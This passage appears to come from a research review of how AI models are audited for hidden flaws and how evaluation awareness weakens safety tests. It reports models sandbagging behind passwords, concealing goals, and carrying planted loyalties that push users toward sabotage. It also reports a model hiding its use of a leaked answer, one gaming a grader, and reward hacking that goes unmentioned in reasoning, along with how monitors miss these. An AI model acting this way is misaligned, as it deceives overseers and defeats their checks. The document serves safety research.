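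Jones and colleagues use this to forecast failures. They measure the probability that each test prompt produces a harmful answer, then see how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts. Suppose the worst prompt in a hundred has a probability of 10<sup>−4</sup> and the worst in a thousand has 10<sup>−3</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. They assume it shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the worst prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of 10<sup>−2.25</sup>, about 0.6 per cent, and the worst in 100,000 about 2 per cent.

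In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. Most of these experiments used the model's output probabilities, which require grey-box access. A smaller experiment that asked questions repeatedly, which needs only black-box access, also gave useful forecasts. The method assumes that test prompts and real ones come from the same population. It would give no warning of a password or another trigger that works completely or not at all.

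### Testing on real conversations

Developers can make tests more like real use by testing on past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes that model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then checks the replacement for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For some of these, the grader also reads the new model's reasoning text, but the method doesn't require access to weights or activations.

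According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and expect better engineering to reduce them. Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last. But for behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation gave the better estimate in 8 of 11 cases.

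Old conversations are only a substitute for future ones. Srivastava's paper gives a bound on the resulting error that applies equally to black-box tests. If at most 5 per cent of new traffic has no counterpart in the old, the substitution changes the estimated risk by at most 0.05 × *L*. That may be acceptable for common misbehaviour, but it does not rule out a disaster that a single request could cause.

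Outside testers don't usually have a company's conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates from it were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outside evaluator with better data might therefore learn more about ordinary failures without further access to the model.

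### Watching after release

Once a model is released, testers can sample the real requests they were trying to imitate. If a fifth of those requests trigger a failure, 14 randomly chosen conversations give a 95 per cent chance of including one, even if a million earlier tests missed it. Somebody still has to recognise the failure. Williams and colleagues checked about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They calculated that they would probably have noticed any that occurred in more than about one in 35,000 replies. A behaviour seven times rarer would probably have appeared at least once, but the audit might have missed it, because they assumed that identifying a behaviour reliably took ten examples.

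Monitoring can sometimes warn a developer before anything goes wrong. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability of a harmful answer among users' requests, so that the developer can act while that probability is still rising. Like their forecasts, this works only for failures that come in degrees.

Monitoring may detect a failure only after it has happened. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A test of a million conversations would have less than a 10 per cent chance of including it, but a service handling a million a day would produce one about every ten days.

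## Do auditors who see inside a model find more?

Testers who don't know what to look for can ask a model millions of questions without finding its worst failure. Access to the model's internals might help them work out where to look. To measure how much it helps, researchers build a "model organism", a model with a deliberate flaw, and have auditors search for the flaw without knowing what it is. Because the researchers know the flaw, they can count how often auditors find it with each kind of access.

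Four experiments of this kind have had mixed results. Fine-tuning was the best way to bring out a hidden ability, but the most successful tools in the largest comparison did not read the model's activations.

### A model with a hidden goal

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Its predictions are sometimes wrong, and a language model can learn to exploit the errors. In the game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), the planted flaw was a general tendency to exploit such errors. The model had learned what reward models favour and acted accordingly, for example by adding chocolate to unsuitable recipes, and it hid this goal when asked about it.

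Three of the four teams that examined the model identified the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that sparse autoencoders could recover the goal, whereas direct questions never revealed it under realistic conditions. A sparse autoencoder is a program that breaks a model's activations down into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong in the conversation.

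The score of three out of four does not show how much access to the weights helped. The teams had different kinds of access, and training data can reveal a flaw without any inspection of the model's activations. If an unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the data, its failure can't be attributed to the lack of either one alone. To separate the two effects, the organisers would need one team with only the weights and another with only the data. They would also need more than one model, and new auditors each time, because auditors who already know a model's flaw can't be tested on finding it.

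In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) later tried a white-box tool on a replica of this model. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights. Researchers train it on hundreds of models with known behaviours until it makes each model describe its own behaviours. The replica had 52 biases, and without the adapter its answers disclosed two of them. With the adapter, its answers disclosed 16 but never mentioned the goal that connected them.

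### A game about concealed abilities

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models and chose the tests. Two of the models were sandbagging, meaning they scored below their true ability, and a password in the prompt restored their full performance. The other three were honest, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. The auditors had to identify the sandbagging models, and could compare each model with a weaker one they knew to be honest.

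The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. They then had another 80 hours in which they could also fine-tune the models. The table gives their confidence, in per cent, that each model was sandbagging, with correct verdicts in bold.

| Model | The truth | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tests | 25 | **96** |
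| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | **93** | 49 |
| Baobab | Honest, with odd habits | 92 | 92 |
| Maple | Honest, with odd habits | 91 | **49** |
| Yew | Honest | 95 | 95 |

The auditors were right about one of five models before fine-tuning and two afterwards. At the halfway point they were confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. The rules may have led them to overstate their confidence, because they could win only by giving sandbaggers at least a 90 per cent probability of sandbagging and honest models at most 50 per cent.

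The transcripts misled the auditors because Cedar made the kind of mistakes a weaker model makes. When a question listed some furniture and several instruments, including five trombones, and asked for the number of instruments, Cedar counted the trombones once and answered 8 instead of 11. The mistake doesn't look deliberate. Yew, by contrast, was a copy of the honest comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors thought it was a larger model, so they expected more of it and found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

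### Probes that the auditors did not trust

The auditors trained their probes on activations from models instructed to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many of the tests, more consistently than they did for any other model. Taylor and colleagues judge that the auditors would have made somewhat better predictions if they had relied more on the probes.

The auditors had reasons to doubt the probes. The probes also reacted to the double negatives in Baobab and Oak, which the auditors could see but had no clean way to correct for. Maple's scores looked high only because the auditors had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and the difference disappeared with a larger set. The probes on Oak did not detect its sandbagging at all.

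The rules also favoured white-box methods. The red team was allowed to train its models to get past black-box tests, but not to train them against detectors that read activations. Probes might have done worse without that restriction. The game therefore shows that a determined developer can defeat transcript reading, but it is not an even comparison between the two kinds of access.

### What one correct example can reveal

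Fine-tuning worked better than anything else the auditors tried. For each test, they chose one transcript in which a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solved a problem correctly. They trained the suspect model on this example many times and then repeated the test. Training on one solved problem may be enough to make a model use chemistry it has already learned, though it won't teach chemistry to a model that has never learned it.

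Cedar's scores rose above the level that its password unlocked. The auditors ran out of time before they could try the training method on Oak's hacking challenges. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. The increase after training is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of a model's ability was hidden.

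Some honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a difficult science test, which is partly why the auditors kept suspecting it. Most models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe because their opponent always made the same moves, so they only had to copy the winning game.

A higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the model can do something dangerous may not need that proof, because the higher score is the better estimate of its ability whether or not it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning to remove sandbagging, and regard detecting it as the harder problem.

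The example has to come from the right kind of task. Training on one science problem improved Cedar's score on the hacking challenges by 17 points, but Oak, which sandbagged only on those challenges, gained almost nothing from examples of other tasks. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests helped with neither model. For open-ended work such as scientific research, there may be no correct example to train on. A model that sandbags to protect its own goals might also resist in ways that a model with a simple password does not, for instance by performing well only when it recognises training.

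Evaluators may not always have to change a model's weights to bring out hidden abilities. *The Elicitation Game*, by Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), found that prompting and fine-tuning could do this but steering could not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that steering, with a better choice of where and how to apply it, matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven models with passwords. Shenoy and colleagues also tested their adapter on Cedar and Oak. It produced claims of sandbagging in 33 per cent of answers, compared with 16 per cent for similar models that were not sandbagging. This difference would be a reason to investigate a model, but it is too weak to establish that the model is sandbagging.

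### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Human auditors are scarce, and testing a handful of models can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and had an AI agent audit them. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations when asked about AI safety. The four models with each behaviour differ in whether they learned it from documents or sample conversations, and in whether they received weaker or stronger training not to admit to it.

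The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released in October 2025. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most runs it had one more tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Three black-box tools did much better:

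- Raw text completion, at 58.0 per cent, gives the model an unfinished text outside any conversation and lets it continue.
- User sampling, at 53.2 per cent, has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- Prefilling, at 51.6 per cent, makes the model's reply begin with words that the auditor has chosen, such as "My secret goal is".

In all three cases, a second AI model wrote a batch of 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the answers to the agent. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same three techniques were no better than chat.

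The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The tools' average effect varied with the type of model.

| How the model learned its behaviour | Training not to admit it | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| From documents | Weaker | 6.7 points better |
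| From documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| From conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point of difference |
| From conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

In one case a white-box tool clearly helped. With chat alone, the agent noticed one model's scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 run out of 16. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw active features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 runs. With activation oracles it succeeded in 14. But prefilling and text completion, which don't use the activations, each reached 15.

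The high score for text completion also depends on the type of model. The agent succeeded with it in about 85 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents. The overall figure is 58 per cent and the groups are of equal size, so the success rate on the other models must have been about 31 per cent. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the tool suits the way the document models were trained. A model that learned its secret from documents will readily produce more documents about it, but an auditor can't assume that a real flaw was learned that way. On the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points.

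### Why good evidence did not always help

Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers examined their output separately, but did not improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give several explanations for it.

The agent often did not use the tool, or used it badly. It never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs where that was available. When it used prefilling, it tended to choose openings that the model might well have written anyway, which defeats the purpose. The second model solved this problem by writing batches of prompts for the agent.

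Tools could also distract the agent. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they did not have. The agent spent its time investigating these, and its success rate fell to 22.3 per cent, well below the rate for chat alone. Petri, a black-box tool that runs a standard set of test conversations and summarises them, also distracted agents. Those that read the summaries asked the model only about a third as many questions of their own.

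Even relevant evidence can be hard to interpret, though it is much easier to see that it fits once somebody has suggested the answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the known test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests, but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code and did not discover the cheating.

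The agent in this experiment was a small model, and a more capable one would probably narrow the gap. It might not close the gap completely, because the human auditors in the sandbagging game had a similar problem with their probes.

### Better tools with the same access

Results for white-box tools also depend on how well the tools are built. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a new version of honesty steering, tested on the models that had learned from documents. With it, the agent found 83 to 91 per cent of the hidden behaviours, compared with 42 to 44 per cent without steering and 35 to 39 per cent with the original steering tool. Both tools need the same access, so the poor result in AuditBench was due to the original tool rather than a limit on what steering can do.

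Shenoy and colleagues tested their introspection adapter on all 56 models. The agent succeeded in 59 per cent of runs with the adapter, 53 per cent with the next-best tool and 44 per cent with the best earlier white-box tool. These figures can be compared only with each other, because Sheshadri and colleagues corrected an error in their training data, retrained the affected models and repeated every test.

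Grey-box access can also be useful. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026), the researchers trained clean copies of the original model to imitate AuditBench models' output probabilities on ordinary chat requests. The copies picked up the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. When questioners pressed them to state their goal, they described the behaviour in an average of 65 per cent of answers, compared with 22 per cent for the models they imitated. The 65 per cent somewhat overstates typical performance because it averages each copy's best result during training. The method was much less effective for models with the stronger training against admission, and for copies built on a different base model. An outside auditor would therefore need the output probabilities and a model closely related to the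 suspect one.

### Black-box tools that the public may not have

The three best tools in AuditBench count as black-box because they need only the model's inputs and outputs. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) had already found that prefilling worked best for extracting facts that models had learned to conceal, such as a secret word or the user's gender. White-box tools also helped, but less than prefilling did.

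These techniques still need more control than an ordinary chat window gives. A chat service adds hidden markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and the user can write only on the user's side. Prefilling means writing on the model's side, and raw text completion means removing the markers. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that it could not prefill replies on OpenAI's models because only Anthropic's programming interface supported this.

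An evaluator with only a normal chat interface is therefore closer to the 35.5 per cent in AuditBench than to the 58.0 per cent. A developer could close much of that gap by letting evaluators control the input format, without showing them any weights or activations.

### A loyalty that black-box audits missed

Lamerton and Roger studied models that encourage a user towards extreme acts, such as sabotage, only if the user already holds extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. Otherwise, the models behave like normal assistants. In test conversations that met both conditions, the three main models encouraged extreme acts about 70 per cent of the time. When the researchers substituted a different politician, the models did so at most once in 100 conversations.

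The researchers then tried five black-box techniques, including direct questions and prefilling, at increasing levels of knowledge. They collected 30 answers per model with each technique at each level.

| What the auditors knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| That models can have hidden goals | 0% |
| That models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| Also the circumstances that activate it | 0% |
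| The politician, but not the circumstances | 0 to 17%, depending on the model and technique |

When thirty answers contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, so a zero for any single technique is not very precise. But all five techniques scored zero on every model at the first three levels, and Petri's longer automated conversations did not reveal the loyalty at those levels either.

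An auditor could in principle test every combination of politician and circumstances. With 200 politicians and 50 sets of circumstances (both invented figures), and 20 conversations for each pair, this would take 200,000 conversations. The auditor would also have to run the same tests on a clean model. When Lamerton and Roger gave Petri both pieces of information, the smallest clean model produced loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations, more than the version with the planted loyalty.

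Checking the training data worked better, and it did not require the auditor to know the politician. The researchers mixed the planted conversations with ordinary ones in different proportions, drew 100 conversations from each mixture and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning they were. When one conversation in eight was planted, Haiku gave seven its highest rating, five of them planted. When one in 32 was planted, it gave three the highest rating, one of them planted. That is enough to start an investigation, but the counts are tiny. The planted conversations also openly encouraged extreme acts, and a careful attacker could write examples that look harmless.

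Lamerton and Roger's experiment is good evidence that black-box audits can miss a narrow flaw. But they did not test any white-box tools, so it doesn't show that an auditor with access to the weights would have found the flaw. They point to earlier work in which simple probes detected other models with hidden triggers, and suggest trying such methods on theirs.

### Are planted flaws like real ones?

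All four experiments assume that a planted flaw is about as hard to find as one that arises by accident. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this by using seven methods to give 61 small models the same harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines in any military discussion. Within each group, the models showed their quirk about equally often. A few of the submarine models were still fairly easy to catch from their answers alone, so the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

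White-box tools worked far better on some of the remaining versions than on others. The versions the researchers made by a process closer to normal development were often among the hardest to read. A white-box tool's success on a typical model organism may therefore overstate how well it would work on a real flaw. The same concern applies to the comparison between tools in AuditBench, where changing the training method alone turned white-box tools' advantage into a disadvantage.

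*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collects odd behaviour that models show on their own, rather than flaws planted by researchers. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 out of 30 attempts, but in only one out of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". This black-box experiment was enough to establish that the names had misled the model.

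The researchers then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to read a conversation and predict whether a proposed change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Access to sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or a third tool that describes activations in words did not improve its predictions. The tools' output usually included both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. This task differs from finding a hidden flaw, and the rules excluded steering, which can test causes directly. The result still casts doubt on whether success with planted flaws carries over to ordinary ones.

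There is some evidence from natural cases that fine-tuning can help find hidden behaviours. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the tendency should pick up the behaviour with fewer changes than one that has to learn it from scratch. They tried this on Qwen3.6, an open model that occasionally claims to have run code when it has not. When only 5 per cent of the trainable weights could change, training the model to make these false claims had 64 per cent of the effect it had when all of them could. With the same limit, the model did not pick up either of two comparison behaviours, lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs.

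The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from a clean one. The auditor does not need to know what triggers the behaviour, but has to guess what the behaviour is and prepare examples of it. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

### Which access helped with which flaw

| Kind of flaw | Access that helped most | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
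| A general hidden goal | Not clear, though sparse autoencoders could recover it | The result does not separate the weights from the training data |
| A concealed ability | Fine-tuning on a correct example of the same task | Honest models can improve too |
| A behaviour learned from documents | Control over the input format, or well-built white-box tools | Real flaws may have other origins |
| A behaviour learned from conversations, with strong training not to admit it | No tool in AuditBench helped much | The agent was a small model |
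| A loyalty that appears only in narrow circumstances | Training data | Nobody tested white-box tools, and the planted data was easy to recognise |

The concealed ability is the strongest case for going beyond black-box access, because prompting failed to reveal it and fine-tuning succeeded on both sandbagging models. De facto white-box access would be enough for this. For the narrow loyalty, the evidence supports only access to the training data, which an evaluator who received the weights alone would not have.

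The value of reading activations is less certain. It gave auditors useful leads in several of these experiments, but they usually had to confirm a lead by questioning the model, and a misleading lead could leave them worse off than if they had only chatted with the model. An auditor with both kinds of access can at least test a suspicion from the activations against the model's behaviour before reporting it.

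## What if the model knows that it is being tested?

An auditor who checks a suspicion against a model's behaviour assumes the model behaves the same in a test as in use, but the model may be able to tell the two apart. In one test by Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, played an assistant called "Aria", whose fictional maker instructed it to work sponsored products into its answers without telling users. A simulated user asked about cooking, and nothing Claude wrote suggested that it recognised a test. Yet a tool that describes activations in words produced the phrase "Meta-evaluation context about advertising integrity".

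Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The term implies only that the model detects a difference between tests and real use and might act on it, not that the model is conscious.

### Why awareness weakens a test

Joe O'Brien's policy report *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes tests of what a model can do from tests of what it tends to do. In a test of ability, a model that knows it is being tested might deliberately underperform, and fine-tuning it on a correct example can sometimes recover the hidden ability. Fine-tuning is less useful for measuring tendencies, such as whether a model deceives its users, because training the model on honest or deceptive examples may change the tendency the evaluator wants to measure.

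Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of the tests, and misbehaves at rate *p* in those and at rate *q* when it notices nothing. Testers will measure a rate of *ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*. If the model rarely suspects a test in real use, its true rate is close to *q*, so the tests understate it by about *a*(*q* − *p*). With invented figures of 80 per cent for *a*, 2 per cent for *p* and 10 per cent for *q*, testers would measure 3.6 per cent instead of about 10. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

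A saboteur had to plant the cryptographic trigger described earlier, which was rare in tests and common in use. The absence of any sign of a test could work in the same way, but a model might learn to respond to it during ordinary training, without a saboteur.

Awareness also does no damage if the model behaves the same either way, since *q* − *p* in the formula is then zero. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to do so. This result is reassuring if the model mistook the tests for real use, or if recognising them would not have changed its behaviour. Evaluators need to know how often a model recognises tests and how much this changes what it does.

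### Awareness in words and in activations

Anthropic distinguishes awareness of being tested that a model states in its reasoning text or answer from awareness that only white-box methods detect. To measure both in Mythos Preview, the company used automated audits, in which another AI system acts out scenarios with the model. The researchers first removed transcripts in which the scenario mentioned evaluation or monitoring. A language model then checked each of Mythos Preview's turns in the remaining transcripts for any statement that it might be in a test.

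To detect unstated awareness of being tested, the researchers used an activation verbalizer, a language model that describes activations in words. They applied it at the marker that opens the model's turn, where Claude often stores information about the response it is about to write. A grader then checked the descriptions for phrases such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation".

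Claude showed no sign of awareness that it was being tested in 83.0 per cent of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4 per cent, and some kind of awareness in the other 7.6 per cent. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports that this awareness was only unstated in 6.5 per cent of all turns and only stated in 0.8 per cent, which leaves 0.3 per cent for turns with both.

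The internal method found awareness in 6.8 per cent of turns, about six times as many as the 1.1 per cent in which Claude mentioned a test. But it missed nearly three-quarters of the turns in which Claude did mention one, so an evaluator with access to the activations would still want to read the text. The verbalizer read only the activations just before each response, so it could have missed suspicions that arose while Claude was writing.

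Counting by turn may understate the problem, because a model that recognises a test once might behave differently for the rest of the conversation. When Anthropic counted by conversation, 28.7 per cent showed some unstated awareness. The rates were particularly high when Claude faced shutdown, had a lot of autonomy in a high-stakes situation or came across evidence of wrongdoing. Safety testers especially want to know how a model behaves in these situations. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between Claude's alignment scores in these scenarios and in the others.

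For comparison, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's own use of Claude for programming. They found unstated awareness in seven turns (roughly 0.3 per cent) and stated awareness in none. This suggests that the verbalizer does not describe everything as a test. But ordinary programming is very different from a shutdown scenario, and Anthropic acknowledges that false suspicions might be more common in real situations with higher stakes.

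Other measurements also show that models recognise evaluations more often than they say so. O'Brien cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but said so in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. For the previous model, the figures were 72 per cent and 11 per cent. Apollo Research cites a later Anthropic result in which descriptions of a model's activations showed signs of awareness 16 per cent of the time, although the model never mentioned it. The researchers used a natural language autoencoder, in which a verbalizer describes the activations in words and a second model tries to rebuild them from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make this possible, so they have to contain information about the activations, but they can still be wrong.

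These percentages come from different tests, so they don't form a trend. In June 2026, Anthropic described the rates for its newer Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized", which it had also found with Opus 4.8.

### How training can spoil reasoning text

Reasoning text is useful grey-box evidence because it can reveal why a model did something. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) used GPT-4o to look for cheating by a stronger model, o3-mini, on programming tasks. Reading o3-mini's reasoning could be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs.

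In one estimation task, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview not to read certain database records, which contained the answer. While fixing another problem, the model ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer by accident. It submitted the leaked number without disclosing this, and widened its uncertainty range to avoid suspicion. In its reasoning, it wrote that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Someone who read only the result would have seen a plausible estimate.

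Developers could penalise a model during training whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut like this. *CoT Monitoring* reports that a small amount of training against a monitor made models more capable and better behaved. But the model can also earn a better score by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which Google saw this happen after a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. The run was small and was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, language about cheating became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4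 per cent.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the total rose in line with the signs of cheating, it would have taken 126 at the end, 46 of them silently. Anyone who tracked only the language about cheating would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. The reasoning text still mentioned almost two-thirds of the shortcuts, so it was still of some use, but it had become a misleading measure of progress.

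Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, and mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Anthropic has disclosed that it made a similar mistake in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Mythos Preview. That mistake might explain part of the gap between Claude's stated and unstated awareness, but a model may also leave things out of its reasoning without any pressure to hide them.

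Keeping penalties away from the reasoning text may not be enough to keep it reliable. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers trained open models on tasks where cheating was possible. When they added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model's outputs, the model learned to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt, possibly because honest-looking reasoning was closer to what the original model would have written.

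Activations can sometimes reveal what the text leaves out. During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are small programs inside a document. It used them anyway and added an unused variable called "No_macro_used", set to "True". The model wrote nothing about a grader, but the verbalizer's output described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. Anthropic did not test whether this reasoning caused the behaviour.

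### Does awareness change behaviour?

Researchers can study how knowing about a test affects a model's behavior by changing the model's awareness and keeping the rest of the test the same. Apollo Research and OpenAI did this with o3, a 2025 reasoning model, by editing its reasoning text. They counted covert actions, in which a model secretly works against the people it is supposed to serve.

When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The two starting rates differ, presumably because the researchers edited different sets of runs. Deleting any passage could change a model's behaviour by disrupting its reasoning, so the removal result would be weak evidence alone. The insertion result strengthens it, because both results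 fit the explanation that awareness of being tested reduced covert actions.

The experiment does not require access to the weights or activations, but the evaluator must be able to edit the reasoning text and have the model continue from the edited version, which most companies do not allow. The experiment also tests only awareness that the model states in its reasoning. After an edit, o3 might still have recognised the test without saying so, in which case the experiment would understate the effect of awareness.

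Anthropic's steering experiments changed the activations instead. For Mythos Preview, the researchers wrote pairs of similar prompts, one in which an agent recognised that it was being tested and one in which it did not. They recorded the activations for each prompt and subtracted one set from the other, which gave a direction for test awareness. They made a second direction from prompts about whether anyone was monitoring the outputs, and a third from prompts about agents that behave differently when observed.

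The researchers then suppressed each direction during the automated audits. They set the change to about a tenth of the typical size of the activations in the model's middle layer, roughly the most they could use without making the outputs strange. As a control, they steered with directions from unrelated sentence pairs, such as one sentence about a train arriving at a station and another about a train leaving it.

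Suppressing the awareness directions made Claude mention tests less often and behave somewhat worse. The largest effect was a greater willingness to help users with harmful requests. It became slightly more willing to follow harmful instructions from the operator, the business that deploys it. Deception scores rose a little, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Even with this steering, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it. The experiment used an early version of Mythos Preview, so the size of the effect may differ in the released model.

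Anthropic had found much the same with Claude Opus 4.6. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's conclusion that suppression modestly increased cooperation with misuse and harmful operator instructions, and had limited effects on its other evaluations.

| Method | What it measures | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning text | Stated awareness | Grey-box |
| Editing the reasoning text | How stated awareness affects behaviour | Grey-box, plus the ability to edit the text and continue from it |
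| Probe or activation verbalizer | Unstated awareness | Grey-box if the developer supplies the activations, otherwise white-box |
| Steering | How the model's internal representation of a test affects behaviour | De facto white-box |

### What else steering might change

The unrelated sentence pairs help rule out the possibility that any change of this size makes Claude behave worse, but the awareness directions could also contain a related concept, such as suspicion of the user.

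In one of the Mythos Preview audits, Claude played a shopping assistant for an illegal online marketplace, and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. Such a request is a reason to suspect both that the user is a criminal and that the scenario is a test. If the model represents both suspicions along the same direction in its activations, suppressing its suspicion of a test will also suppress its suspicion of the user, and Claude will become less careful with real criminals.

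Anthropic raised the possibility that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, and that it might do the same in real use. A model steered to suppress its awareness of being tested would then be less cautious than the one people use, and the experiment would overstate the danger. Mowshowitz comments that this should not be very difficult to test. Researchers could steer the model on past misuse attempts by real users in which it showed no sign of suspecting a test. If it still became more cooperative, the steering must be affecting more than its awareness of being tested.

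Steering could also do too little. According to Mowshowitz's summary, suppression made Opus 4.6 mention being in a test less often but generally had much less effect on its unstated awareness. The model might therefore still hold back somewhat, and the experiment would understate the danger. Since steering can lead an experiment to overstate or understate the danger, evaluators can't treat a steered model's misbehaviour rate as an upper or a lower limit on the rate in real use.

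### Belief or test-like wording?

A probe for awareness might only detect the kind of wording that testers use. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, examined this problem in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They built a probe by asking the model whether it was being evaluated and subtracting the activations for the answer "no" from those for "yes".

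They then checked whether the probe could tell test prompts from real ones. Given one of each, chosen at random, it scored the test prompt higher about 82 per cent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent, judging by the prompt's length achieved 58, and counting special characters achieved 60, so the probe was detecting more than these crude cues.

But the probe also gave high scores to real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark problems. A student's homework question could easily trigger it. These scores might be false alarms, or the model might be treating real requests as tests. We can't tell which from the score alone, because wording is much of the evidence a model has about its situation.

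Anthropic's probe for Mythos Preview has a similar weakness. The researchers built it from pairs of prompts that described the same situation, but only one prompt in each pair stated that it was a test. They found the probe somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. They were more confident in transcripts that both methods clearly flagged, including the conversations about sponsored products and uranium. But agreement between the two methods doesn't show that what they detect affects behaviour.

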